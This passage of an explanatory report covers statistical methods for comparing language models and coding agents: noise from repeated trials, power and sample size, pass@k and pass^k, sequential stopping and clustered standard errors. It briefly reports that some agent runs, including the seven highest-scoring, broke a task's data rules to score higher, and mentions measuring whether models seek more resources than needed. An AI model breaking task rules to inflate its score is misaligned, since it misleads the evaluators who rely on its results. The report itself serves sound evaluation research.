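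Bjarnason and colleagues give an example in which Qwen3-32B had to add a method to Django, a web framework. Two runs at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens. One then continued with a plan to search for a particular class, and the other with a plan to check the source code. In the first run, the model searched a single file, put the new method in the wrong place and broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole directory, found the right place and passed. The example shows how a small change in wording can decide the outcome, though not how often it does.

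Some systems vary less. Chen and colleagues found that only 0.7%, 2.0% and 2.7% of results ever changed across reruns at temperature 0 on the three model services they tested. *ReasonBENCH* (2025), which tests reasoning strategies, did find variation at temperature 0. Evaluators therefore need to measure the variation for their own model, provider and tasks.

Lowering the temperature can also change the average score. DeepSWE-preview's average fell from 31.4% at the recommended temperature to 20.4% at temperature 0 in the same harness. To measure how a model performs at its normal temperature, evaluators should keep that temperature and average over more trials.

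### Estimating the noise from repeated trials

To measure both components, evaluators need at least two trials per task from each system and a record of every result by task. Zhou considers two or three runs enough to estimate the components. The calculation has four steps:

1. For each task, calculate the variance of the K results, dividing by K − 1. The average over all tasks is the system's prediction variance.
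2. For each task, subtract B's average score from A's. Calculate the variance of these differences across tasks.
3. From that variance, subtract A's prediction variance divided by its number of trials per task, and do the same for B. This leaves the data variance of the difference.
4. For a planned number of trials, add the data variance to each system's prediction variance divided by its planned trials per task. Divide the sum by the number of tasks and take the square root. The noise floor is 1.96 times this standard error.

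The subtraction in step 3 is necessary because an average of a few trials still contains prediction noise. In the earlier example, the variance of A's task averages over four trials would be about 0.085, almost twice the true data variance of 0.044. Adding tasks doesn't correct this. Wang found that omitting the subtraction left a typical error of 70% in the paired data variance, even with 2,000 mathematics problems and five answers to each.

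Many researchers calculate the standard deviation of the run averages and ignore the task-level results, which wastes most of the information. In Wang's simulation of 100 tasks and five runs, the task-level estimate of the prediction variance was about 22 times more precise than the estimate from the run averages. With three runs, the 95% interval for a standard deviation calculated from the averages extends from about half to more than six times the estimate.

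Comparing the two estimates is still useful because the task-level calculation assumes that tasks vary independently, but a slow provider can affect a whole run at once. If the run averages vary much more than the task-level results predict, evaluators should look for a shared cause before continuing.

*Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* applied the noise measured in its baseline agents to 15 modified versions that it ran only once each. This saves many trials but assumes that the modifications don't change how consistent the agent is. Running a modified version a few more times can test that assumption.

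If a judge model grades an agent's outputs, evaluators can regrade the same outputs to separate the judge's noise from the agent's. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools and images, reports standard deviations of 0.70 and 1.21 points for repeated agent runs and 0.79 and 0.95 points for repeated grading.

### Comparing a system with itself

A null test checks the noise estimate by comparing a system with itself. The evaluators collect two separate sets of trials from the same system, label them as different systems, and run the full analysis. The true difference is zero, so about 5% of the 95% intervals should exclude zero. If many more do, the intervals are too narrow or the conditions changed between the two sets. Reusing the same trials in both sets would make the noise look too small, because the sets would share the same random variation as well as the same task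 difficulties.

Kaplan (2026) ran this test in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, while studying how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour. Each of 40 model configurations answered every question twice. On questions about whether a model would seek more resources than it needed, the interval excluded zero for 2 of the 40. That is the number expected by chance at a 5% rate, though 40 tests are too few to confirm the rate precisely.

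*SPRING-5* (2026), a benchmark that tests how well models repair documentation for software tools, shows why evaluators should measure noise directly. Repeated evaluations of identical documentation differed by a factor of 0.64 to 1.56 at the 95% level, so about one comparison in eight crossed a conventional win threshold by chance. An earlier estimate that required fewer resources had shown no false wins for one of the models, but the direct measurement put that model's false-win rate at about one in eleven.

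A null test can also check the software. In earlier work on making models run faster, Kaplan studied speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes tokens and the full model accepts or replaces them. In the strict version, the outputs have the same probabilities as the full model's, apart from rounding, so any difference in quality beyond noise points to a mistake in the implementation. The test caught two such mistakes during development, which would otherwise have looked like effects of the method on quality.

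A null test can't reveal a fault that affects only one system in the real comparison, such as a parser that misreads system B's answers. A useless evaluation can also pass the test, because a grader that gives every answer the same score always produces a difference of zero.

### Detecting a known difference

Evaluators can rule out a grader that misses real differences by running a positive control, a comparison between systems already known to differ. They might compare a model with a clearly weaker version or with a copy they have deliberately damaged. The evaluation should detect the difference in the right direction and at roughly the right size.

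In his study of faster models, Kaplan used two methods that skip some of the model's layers. Earlier measurements had put the loss of quality at 0.59 and 1.05 points on a seven-point scale. The evaluation detected both losses and ranked them correctly, but both were about twice as large as predicted. Kaplan attributes this to a different way of sampling answers and to added mathematics and coding problems that were harder. The size of a difference on one set of tasks may therefore be only a rough guide to its size on another.

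To study behaviour, Kaplan fine-tuned models on medical advice and varied the share of harmful answers. Qwen3.5-9B gave acceptable replies to the questions about resources 12 points less often when fine-tuned on only harmful answers than on only correct ones (95% interval 8 to 17).

The other results show that a positive control should use the same settings as the real comparison. The evaluation found almost no change in a model trained on answers that were three-quarters harmful when its reasoning was on. With reasoning off, the same model's rate of acceptable replies was 30 percentage points lower than that of the version trained on correct answers. An evaluator who ran the control with reasoning off would learn little about whether the evaluation could detect the change with reasoning on.

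### Intervals with only run-to-run noise

Researchers disagree about whether a confidence interval may leave out data noise. Wang calls the intervals in the paper that introduced Terminal-Bench "incorrect" because they include only prediction noise. Such an interval would have zero width for two models that never change their answers and got 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions right, even though another 100 questions could easily reverse their order.

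*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) argues for confidence intervals that treat the set of problems as fixed. If the claim is about a published benchmark, anyone who repeats the evaluation will use the same problems, so differences in their difficulty aren't sampling noise. Wang accepts this approach when people care about the specific questions, as with important unsolved problems.

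The disagreement is therefore mostly about what readers will infer from the interval. An interval that includes only prediction noise is appropriate for a claim about the listed tasks but too narrow for a claim about similar tasks in general, so evaluators who report one should say that it applies only to the listed tasks.

One common formula is wrong for both claims. It treats every trial as an independent observation and divides p(1 − p) by the total number of trials. With ten trials on each of 500 tasks, it gives model A a standard error of 0.64 points. The correct value is 0.57 for these tasks and 1.10 for new tasks of the same kind. On the code benchmark that Zhou studied, the resulting intervals were about twice the correct width for the fixed problems and half the correct width for new ones.

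Even an interval that includes data noise can be too narrow if the tasks come in groups. Ten bugs from the same code repository are often similar, so they provide less information than ten bugs from different repositories. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) examined this on GSM-Symbolic, a set of mathematics problems. When the problems came from fewer sources, the true spread of scores tripled, but the width of the usual interval barely changed. Its coverage, the share of intervals containing the true value, fell from 99% to 54%.

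Multiplying the standard error by √(1 + (V − 1)ρ) corrects for correlation between results on tasks from the same source, where V is the number of tasks from each source and ρ is that correlation. For ten problems from each of ten sources, this raised the standard error from 3.4 points to 9.4, close to the measured 9.2. Wang's measurements don't include this correction, so his rule of thumb may give too low a noise floor for benchmarks with few sources.

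### Intraclass correlation

Two systems with the same average score can differ in how consistently they handle each task. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, by Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, recommends reporting the intraclass correlation (ICC) alongside the score. The ICC is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks. An ICC of 1 means that each task gets the same result on every trial, while an ICC of 0 means that all of the variation comes from differences between trials of the same task.

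They give the example of two agents that both score 73%, one with an ICC of 0.66 and the other with 0.30. On a fixed set of 500 tasks, the standard deviation of the score from run to run would be 1.2 points for the first agent and 1.7 for the second. A single trial is also better evidence of whether the first agent can do a particular task than it is for the second.

On the hardest questions in GAIA, a benchmark that requires reasoning and tools, GPT-4o had an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.30 over 64 trials per question, and GPT-5 had 0.63. With only two trials, the estimates were 0.43 and 0.69. The formula that Mustahsan and colleagues give for the data variance doesn't correct for a small number of trials. With two trials, that omission alone would raise GPT-5's ICC from 0.63 to 0.69. An ICC calculated from a few trials without the correction therefore makes an agent look more consistent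 than it is.

A low ICC can also mean that the tasks are equally difficult. An agent with a 95% chance of passing every task has an ICC of 0, although it is quite reliable. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend trusting an improvement in accuracy only if the ICC also rises. This is too strict, because the ICC would stay at 0 if a new agent raised the chance of success on every task from 71% to 95%. The prediction variance measures the noise more directly, and the ICC is most useful for comparing consistency on the same tasks.

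### Fifty-two identical runs

A company that wants an agent for one job can't average the noise over hundreds of tasks. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, studied this situation with a single task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. They scored each finished program by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one. They tested three coding agents with each of two models and ran each combination 52 times under the same settings.

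The average scores of the six combinations differed by no more than 0.0095. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107, so rerunning a single combination typically changed its score by more than the gap between the highest and lowest averages. When the researchers compared two agents on the same model using three runs of each, the agent with the lower average came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Ranking the agents reliably would have taken dozens of runs of each, and in some cases more than a hundred.

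Ten of the 312 runs, including the seven with the highest scores, broke the task's rules about data. Leaving out those ten runs reduced the typical standard deviation from 0.0133 to 0.0107. How evaluators score rule-breaking can therefore change the noise floor as well as the averages.

As a positive control, the researchers also replaced one of the models with a larger one from the same family. The average score rose by 0.0091, more than seven standard errors, so the experiment could detect a real difference. But the smaller model scored higher in 28% of the comparisons between single runs of the two models.

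The researchers measured noise on one task, and other tasks may vary more or less. The measurement includes the effects of any changes the model providers made during the tests. The researchers consider this appropriate because a company using a hosted model would experience the same changes.

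## Choosing the number of trials and tasks

Once evaluators know how noisy their scores are, they can calculate how much data they need. That amount depends mostly on the smallest difference they want to detect. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many tasks, so it helps to decide first which differences matter.

Suppose a company uses model B for 10,000 requests a month, and each failure costs $2 to fix. Model A would cost $800 a month more. To pay for itself, A has to prevent 400 failures a month, or 4 in every 100 requests. If the benchmark resembles the requests, the company needs an evaluation that can detect a lead of 4 points, and would waste money on one that can detect half a point.

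The lead in a small early test is a poor target because it is noisy. If chance inflates it, the evaluators would plan too few trials.

### Power and the minimum detectable difference

The power of an evaluation is the probability that it will produce a statistically significant result, usually at the 5% level, when there is a true difference of a given size. Evaluators commonly aim for 80% power, which means missing one in five real differences of that size.

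Power depends on the standard error of the paired difference:

standard error = √((D + P/K) / N)

D is the data variance of the difference, P is the sum of the two models' prediction variances, K is the number of trials per task and N is the number of tasks. Evaluators can estimate D and P from repeated trials, as described in the discussion of the noise floor.

A result is significant at the 5% level if the observed difference exceeds the noise floor of 1.96 standard errors. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed difference would fall below that threshold half the time. For the observed difference to exceed the threshold 80% of the time, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors larger, so the minimum detectable difference is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Miller gives a more general formula that allows other levels of significance and power, and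 different numbers of trials for the two models.

### A plan for 500 tasks

Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks, D is 0.05 and P is 0.30. These values are invented, but they give a standard error for single runs close to the one in the earlier example with easier and harder tasks.

| Trials per task | Trials per model | Standard error (points) | Minimum detectable difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
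| 1 | 500 | 2.6 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 2,500 | 1.5 | 4.2 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.0 | 2.8 |

The first few added trials reduce the minimum detectable difference the most. Going from one trial to five lowers it by 3.2 points, and going from five to 20 lowers it by another 1.0. More trials cannot lower it below 2.8 points, the limit set by data noise.

If A is truly 2 points better, one run of each model will detect this only about 12% of the time. The observed lead has to be at least 5.2 points to be significant, so any significant result in A's favour will overstate its lead by a factor of 2.6 or more. The evaluators can learn very little from a result that isn't significant, since it was likely whether or not A was better.

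The company that needs to detect a 4-point lead could use six trials per task, which gives a minimum detectable difference of 4.0 points. But detecting that lead only shows that it isn't zero. For the company to have an 80% chance of showing that A's lead is *more than* 4 points, the true lead would have to be about 8.

In *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare two models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Granite-4.1-8B led Phi-4 by 0.71 points. After 20 runs, this was enough to conclude that Granite was better, but not that it was better by more than 1 point.

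### New tasks or more trials

To detect a 2-point difference, evaluators can set 2.8 standard errors equal to 0.02 and solve for the number of tasks:

N = 2.8² × (D + P/K) / 0.02²

| Trials per task | Tasks needed | Trials per model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,860 | 6,860 |
| 5 | 2,156 | 10,780 |
| 20 | 1,274 | 25,480 |
| Unlimited | 980 | Unlimited |

With fewer than 980 tasks, no number of repeats is enough to reliably detect a 2-point difference in performance on tasks of this kind, so the 500-task benchmark is too small.

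Running one trial on each of many tasks takes the fewest total trials to reach a given level of noise. A trial on a new task reduces both kinds of noise, while another trial on an old task reduces only the prediction noise. If evaluators have a large pool of good tasks and can't run them all several times, they should run unused tasks before repeating any.

Repeating trials is worthwhile when new tasks are expensive to write and check. In this example, running five trials per task instead of one saves 4,704 tasks but adds 7,840 trials across the two models. Five trials per task is therefore cheaper if creating a task costs more than running about 1.7 trials. This is likely for agent benchmarks, where each task may need its own environment and tests.

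The cheapest number of trials per task is approximately:

K = √((P/D) × (cost of a new task / cost of one trial of each model))

If a new task costs six times as much as running both models on it once, K is √(6 × 6) = 6, and the evaluators need 1,960 tasks. If existing tasks are free to use, the formula gives a K below one, so they should run each task once.

The new tasks have to come from the same population as the old ones. Adding 1,000 easy tasks would change what the benchmark measures.

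Miller suggests that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000 questions. He bases this on an example in which detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, but the example assumes no prediction noise. With one trial per question and the prediction variance from another of his examples, the number would rise to about 3,900. The 1,000-question guideline is therefore too low for many benchmarks that give each model one attempt per question.

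Many existing benchmarks are much smaller, and repeated trials are often the only way to make their results more precise. Miller calculates that on 198 questions, the size of GPQA-Diamond, going from one trial per question to ten lowers the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. That is still too large to distinguish two models a few points apart.

### Counting runs on a fixed task list

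A claim about only the listed tasks needs less data. The D term drops out of the formula, and evaluators can keep reducing the standard error by adding runs. In the 500-task example, 12 runs of each model are enough to detect a 2-point difference on those tasks.

Bjarnason and colleagues used the standard deviations they measured on SWE-bench Verified to calculate how many runs are needed. Their formula is n = 2 × (2.8σ/Δ)², where n is the number of runs of each agent, σ is the standard deviation of a single run's score and Δ is the difference to detect. The table shows their results for 80% power at the 5% significance level, with columns for the lowest, median and highest standard deviations they measured.

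| Difference to detect | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |
| 10 points | 1 run | 1 run | 1 run |

At the median standard deviation, detecting a 2-point difference takes 9 runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. For the 2-point difference, tightening the significance level to 1% raises the number of runs from 9 to 14, and requiring 95% power at the usual 5% level raises it to 15.

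The smallest run counts in the table may be unreliable because the formula treats σ as known. Evaluators who plan so few runs need a good estimate of σ from earlier data or the task-level results.

These counts also ignore data noise. For 500 tasks, a standard deviation of 1.5 points corresponds to a P of 0.225. If D is 0.05, nine runs have 80% power to detect a 2-point difference on the listed tasks, but only about 37% power to detect it for tasks of that kind in general. Even unlimited runs would raise that 37% to only about 52%. A developer can use the table directly to find out whether a change helps on SWE-bench Verified, but needs more tasks to find out whether it helps with fixing software bugs in general.

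### pass@k and pass^k

Evaluators can also use repeated trials to estimate how a system will perform when people use it more than once. The usual measures are pass@k (at least one success in k attempts) and pass^k (success in all k), each averaged over the tasks. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of customer-service conversations, introduced pass^k to measure reliability.

Suppose a task has n trials, of which c succeeded. The estimates for that task are:

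pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. Of all possible sets of k trials from the n that the evaluators ran, the formulas count those with at least one success or those with only successes.

For example, suppose an agent succeeds in three of five trials and k is 2. Of the ten possible pairs of trials, one contains two failures, so pass@2 is 0.9. Three pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 0.3.

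Treating the observed success rate as the true probability underestimates pass@k and overestimates pass^k on average. With the observed rate of 0.6, this method gives 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 for pass@2 and 0.6² = 0.36 for pass^2. The counting formula for pass@k is unbiased, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains, and so is the one for pass^k.

Both formulas require trials that don't affect one another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this holds when earlier attempts leave the external state unchanged for later ones. If an agent cancels a customer's booking in one trial and the harness doesn't restore it, the next trial tests a different task.

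pass@k suits work where a person or program can reliably recognise a correct answer, such as writing code that has thorough tests. pass^k suits work where each attempt has consequences, such as handling refunds. The choice can change which model looks best. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gave each model 20 trials on each of 507 business tasks. Kimi K3 had the highest pass@20, at 93.9%, but its pass^20 was only 17.6%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 47.5%. GPT-6 Astra came fifth on pass@1, with 58.3%, but second on pass^20, with 46.9%.

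The pass^20 figures use the shortcut, so they are probably somewhat too high. A task with 19 successes in 20 trials contributes 0.95²⁰, or 0.36, instead of the zero that the counting formula would give. The error matters most for models that succeed on nearly every trial of many tasks, and it could affect the ranking of models as close as Opus 5 and Astra.

Results for either measure still need to include the number of trials, n, because it determines how precise the estimate is, whereas k describes how people will use the system. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of success on a task, so its true pass^5 is 33%. With only five trials, the estimate for that task can only be 0 or 1. With 50 trials, it will usually be much closer to 33%, but both results would be labelled "pass^5".

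Bjarnason and colleagues recommend reporting pass@k, the probability that at least one of k trials succeeds, as an optimistic bound and pass^k, the probability that all k succeed, as a pessimistic one. For DeepSWE-preview in one harness, pass@1 was 34.4%, pass@5 was 52.9% and pass^5 was 15.5%. The gap between pass@5 and pass^5 isn't a confidence interval, because more trials would make each figure more precise without bringing the two closer together.

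### Pilot runs and uneven budgets

A pilot run supplies the estimates of D and P. It might use 100 tasks, with three trials per task for each model. In Wang's simulations, the typical error of his variance estimates was below 25% with 100 tasks and below 13% with 400. If the estimate of total variance is 25% too low, the planned number of tasks will also be 25% too low, but the minimum detectable difference will be only about 15% larger than planned.

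The data variance, D, is the hardest part to estimate because it is often small. A pilot's estimate of D may even be negative after correction for prediction noise. Setting D to zero would then make repeats look more useful than they are, so evaluators should also run the calculation with a higher value, such as one from a similar benchmark.

Evaluators don't have to give both models the same number of trials. Suppose a trial costs $4 for A and $1 for B, and each model has a prediction variance of 0.15. Six trials of each cost $30 per task and add 0.05 to the variance of the per-task score difference. Five trials of A and ten of B also cost $30 but add only 0.045.

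Evaluators can run more trials on some tasks than on others. A model has a prediction variance of 0.25 on a task it passes half the time, but only 0.01 on a task it passes 99% of the time. If half of the tasks are of each kind, running ten trials on each uncertain task and two on each of the others reduces the prediction variance of the model's mean score by about 30% compared with running six on every task. Evaluators must then average the trials within each task before averaging across tasks, or each uncertain task will count five times as much as each of the others.

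Evaluators should use a pilot to set the number of trials and tasks, and leave the pilot results out of the final score. Choosing the number of trials based on results that count towards the score can bias that score. Suppose a model passes every task half the time, and the evaluators run a second trial only if the first fails. On average, half of the tasks will score 1, a quarter will score 0.5 and a quarter will score 0, for a mean of 62.5% instead of 50%.

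Some software allocates trials during the evaluation. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that works with Inspect. The tool repeatedly estimates a range for the model's score and for its success rate on each task, and stops collecting data once a range is narrow enough or has almost stopped shrinking. When a model's estimated score is below 1%, the tool treats the range as five times as wide, so that it doesn't stop before a rare success occurs.

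Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, most with 200 tasks and ten trials each. He ran all the trials and checked where the tool would have stopped. Stopping there would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials and changed the scores by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 points at most.

Those savings are impressive for estimating one model's score, but the tool's precision target is too loose for comparing models with similar scores. It was set to estimate each score to within about 2.5 points, and its largest error was bigger than A's 2-point lead over B. With continuous scores, it stopped after 54 to 142 trials, before the model had attempted all 200 tasks. Two models could therefore be tested on different tasks, which would weaken a paired comparison.

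The ranges can also be less reliable than they appear. In one simulation of pass-or-fail scores, ranges that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. Pilditch says the tool guarantees the width of the range but not how often it contains the true value.

### Stopping when the result looks significant

Checking results as they arrive and stopping as soon as A's lead becomes significant produces too many false positives, just as repeated z-tests do when evaluators monitor a judge. Each check gives a random lead another chance to cross the significance threshold, and stopping at that point excludes later results that could shrink the lead.

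Testing at the 5% level at five equally spaced points during data collection raises the chance of a false positive to about 14%, and testing at ten points raises it to about 19%. Adding data after a disappointing result also raises this chance. If evaluators double the number of tasks whenever the first result isn't significant, and then test again, it rises to about 8%.

A valid sequential test corrects for the extra looks at the data. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) uses group sequential testing, a method from clinical trials. The evaluators decide in advance how many times they will look, and apply a stricter threshold than usual at each look. The paper uses Stuart Pocock's version, in which the threshold is the same at every look. For five looks it is 2.41 standard errors instead of 1.96, which keeps the overall chance of a false positive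 at 5%.

With the stricter threshold, evaluators need about 23% more tasks if they never stop early. In the example that needed 2,156 tasks for a 2-point difference, the maximum would rise to about 2,650. But evaluators will often finish much sooner if the true difference is large.

Arviv and colleagues tested this on 1,000 pairs of models that work with images and text. When two models differed by more than 2 points, the method usually saved at least 60% of the examples. When they differed by less than 1.2 points, it typically used the full dataset without reaching significance.

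The sequential method separated 76% of the pairs, compared with 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 examples, but it could use up to 14,400 examples. Arviv and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed-size test is more powerful for the same number of examples. Their result shows the danger of choosing a small sample without calculating its power.

Evaluators can also stop without a clear winner, for example when the data show that the models differ by less than 2 points or when a useful improvement has become very unlikely. Arviv and colleagues simulated a decision about replacing a model, where the new one had to be at least 2 points better, and needed 63% of the examples on average.

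Group sequential tests require a planned number of looks at the data, which is awkward for a leaderboard that people check after every update. Gao and colleagues' method allows a look after every complete run. Like the test for a changed judge described earlier, it accumulates evidence in a tally that rarely grows large by chance. It limits the probability of ever making a false claim about any pair of models to 5%. In simulations with ten models, three methods designed for a single analysis exceeded this limit when applied after every run.

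On GSM8K, the new method separated 41 of 45 pairs of models after two runs, but it still hadn't separated three closely matched models after 20. The method's guarantee applies only to the fixed set of problems, a limitation it shares with Bjarnason and colleagues' table. It also requires independent runs, and Gao and colleagues warn that different random seeds don't ensure independence if the runs share a cache or a provider's state.

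*Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten evaluations, similarly concludes that comparing models of similar ability may require almost the whole benchmark. Sequential tests are most useful for quickly eliminating weak candidates from a large group. For two models that are probably within a few points of each other, a fixed plan is simpler and often requires no more testing.

Early stopping also exaggerates the size of a lead. Suppose evaluators run one trial per task on the 500-task benchmark and check the results after every 100 tasks. At the first check, the standard error is 5.9 points, so A must lead by at least 14 points for them to stop. If A's true lead is 7 points and they stop there, they will report at least twice that. Evaluators who need an accurate estimate of the lead, not just which model is better, should run all the planned tasks.

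## Testing whether the difference exceeds the noise

Suppose the evaluators run the planned 500 tasks with five trials each. A passes 61% of its 2,500 trials and B passes 58%, and the variances match those in the plan. The standard error of the paired difference is √((0.05 + 0.30/5) / 500), or 1.48 points, so the 95% interval for A's 3.0-point lead runs from about 0.1 to 5.9. The interval excludes zero, so the lead is statistically significant.

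An unpaired analysis of the same results leads to a different conclusion because its interval includes zero. Each model has a data variance of 0.09 and a prediction variance of 0.15. Treating the two scores as independent gives a standard error of √(2 × (0.09 + 0.15/5) / 500), or 2.19 points, and an interval from −1.3 to 7.3 points.

The unpaired interval is wider because it allows for the possibility that A got easier tasks than B by chance. Both models attempted the same 500 tasks, so the paired interval is the right one. Its width depends on the correlation between the two models' task scores, which is 0.54 here. Anthropic found correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for leading models on popular benchmarks. At 0.3, the paired interval would run from −0.6 to 6.6 and include zero, and at 0.7 it would run from 0.6 to 5.4.

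Even the paired result is weak evidence. Its p-value is 0.043, and if A had passed three fewer of its 2,500 trials, the interval would have included zero. If A's true lead is 3.0 points, a repeat of the evaluation with new tasks would be significant only about half the time. The interval is also too wide to show whether A has the 4-point lead that the company needs to justify A's higher price. The evidence is stronger for a claim about only these 500 tasks, where the interval runs from 0.9 to 5.1.

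### Miller's recommendations

Much current advice on analysing evaluations builds on five recommendations that Miller made in 2024:

1. Treat the tasks as a sample from a larger population, and calculate the standard error from the task scores.
2. Correct the standard error when tasks come in related groups.
3. Reduce prediction noise by averaging several answers to each task. If the model answers a multiple-choice question without reasoning first, use the probability it gives to the correct option as its score. A model that gives the right letter a probability of 0.8 scores 0.8, and there is no need to repeat the question.
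4. Compare two models using their score differences on each task.
5. Calculate beforehand whether the evaluation can detect the difference of interest.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. In one of his examples, a model's chances of answering true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, each chance becomes either 0 or 1, which triples their variance from 1/12 to 1/4.

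Miller illustrates the analysis with two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on MATH, a mathematics benchmark. Dreadnought leads by 3.1 points on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and by 2.7 points on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages. Only Galleon's lead is statistically significant. The confidence interval for Dreadnought's lead on MGSM runs from −0.7 to 6.1. That lead would have looked significant if Miller had treated the translations of each problem as unrelated tasks.

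*evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that applies these methods to paired, grouped and many-model comparisons. Its routines are decades old, so when people don't use them, the main reason is habit rather than a lack of statistical theory.

### Tasks that share a source

The correction for related tasks can change a verdict. Suppose A and B each attempt 12 tasks once, with the tasks drawn from four code repositories. A difference of +1 means only A passed, −1 means only B passed, and 0 means both had the same result. The mean difference is 0.25.

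| Repository | Differences | Differences minus 0.25 | Sum for the repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | +1, +1, +1 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 2.25 |
| X | +1, +1, 0 | 0.75, 0.75, −0.25 | 1.25 |
| Y | 0, 0, 0 | −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 | −0.75 |
| Z | −1, −1, 0 | −1.25, −1.25, −0.25 | −2.75 |

To get an ordinary standard error, the evaluators square the 12 values in the third column, add the squares, take the square root and divide by 12. This gives √6.25 / 12, or 21 points. To get the clustered standard error, they square the four repository sums instead, which gives √14.75 / 12, or 32 points. If tasks from the same repository were unrelated, positive and negative values would tend to cancel within each sum, and the two results would be similar. Here A does well throughout W and badly in most of Z, so the 12 tasks provide less information than 12 unrelated ones.

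Miller measured the effect on three benchmarks using Anthropic's models:

| Benchmark | What related tasks share | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | A passage of text | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | A problem in several languages | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | A passage of text | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

By this measure, DROP's 9,622 questions give a score only about as precise as 1,000 unrelated questions would. These figures apply to a single model's score. The effect on a paired difference may be smaller, because a passage's difficulty cancels out when it is the same for both models. The correction is still needed if A's lead varies from passage to passage.

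A small correlation between tasks is enough to put A's 3.0-point lead within the noise. Suppose the 500 tasks come from 50 repositories, ten from each. If the score differences on tasks from the same repository have a correlation of 0.01, the standard error rises by 4% and the interval includes zero. If the correlation is 0.05, the interval runs from −0.5 to 6.5.

Clustered standard errors are unreliable when there are few sources. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* tested a related method, the cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole sources at random and recalculates the score. With 40 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the method's 95% intervals contained the true score 91% of the time when the tasks came from eight repositories, 53% when they came from two, and never when they came from one, because differences between repositories can't be estimated from a single repository.

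The study solved this by estimating the correlation from ten earlier systems' public results and widening the ordinary interval accordingly. This raised coverage to 94% or 95%, even with one repository. The study looked only at single scores, so evaluators who compare two models would need to estimate the correlation from earlier score differences.

### Benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred tasks

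The usual interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of many independent scores roughly follows a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tests this interval on small simulated benchmarks, where the true answer is known.

Each experiment used 100 randomly drawn true success rates and, for each rate, 200 simulated evaluations at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 tasks). For a single model with 100 tasks, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. That average includes success rates near 0% and 100%, where the usual interval performs worst.

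The usual interval fails most visibly when a model passes all 20 tasks in a small benchmark. It then runs from 100% to 100%, as if there were no uncertainty. If the model passes 19, the interval runs from 85% to an impossible 105%. The Wilson interval avoids both problems by moving the estimate towards 50%, and moves it further when there are fewer tasks. It gives 84% to 100% for 20 passes and 76% to 99% for 19. On a large benchmark the choice hardly matters. For 355 passes in 500 tasks, the Wilson interval runs from 66.9% to 74.8%, and the usual one from 67.0% to 75.0%.

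Bowyer and colleagues also simulated related tasks and comparisons between two models. The usual intervals were again too narrow, and Miller's clustered standard errors didn't fix this on small benchmarks. When both models attempted the same small set of tasks, every non-Bayesian method tested fell well short of its stated coverage. Bootstrap intervals performed poorly throughout.

For a single score, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval that initially treats all success rates as equally likely. For a paired comparison, they recommend a Bayesian method that draws 10,000 possible combinations of the two models' success rates and the correlation between their results. The method weights each combination by how well it fits the data, then gives the range containing the middle 95% of the differences between the two success rates. The same calculation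 gives the probability that A is better than B.

They answer two common objections to Bayesian methods. The first is that the starting assumptions affect the result. When they simulated models that were mostly strong or mostly weak, their intervals generally still did at least as well as the usual ones. The second is that the methods require extra computation, which they consider negligible compared with running the models.

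Anglin (2026) later found support for much of their case in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*. In separate simulations with 10 to 250 items, the usual interval and the basic bootstrap were again the least accurate. Those simulations covered single scores, so they don't show which method is best for comparing models.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also warns against bootstrap intervals for small evaluations. But he reports that a Bayesian paired method, apparently the one from Bowyer and colleagues, deteriorates beyond about 125 tasks, which conflicts with their claim that their methods do no worse on large benchmarks. The method may deteriorate because a larger dataset rules out most of the 10,000 random combinations, leaving too few for a stable interval.

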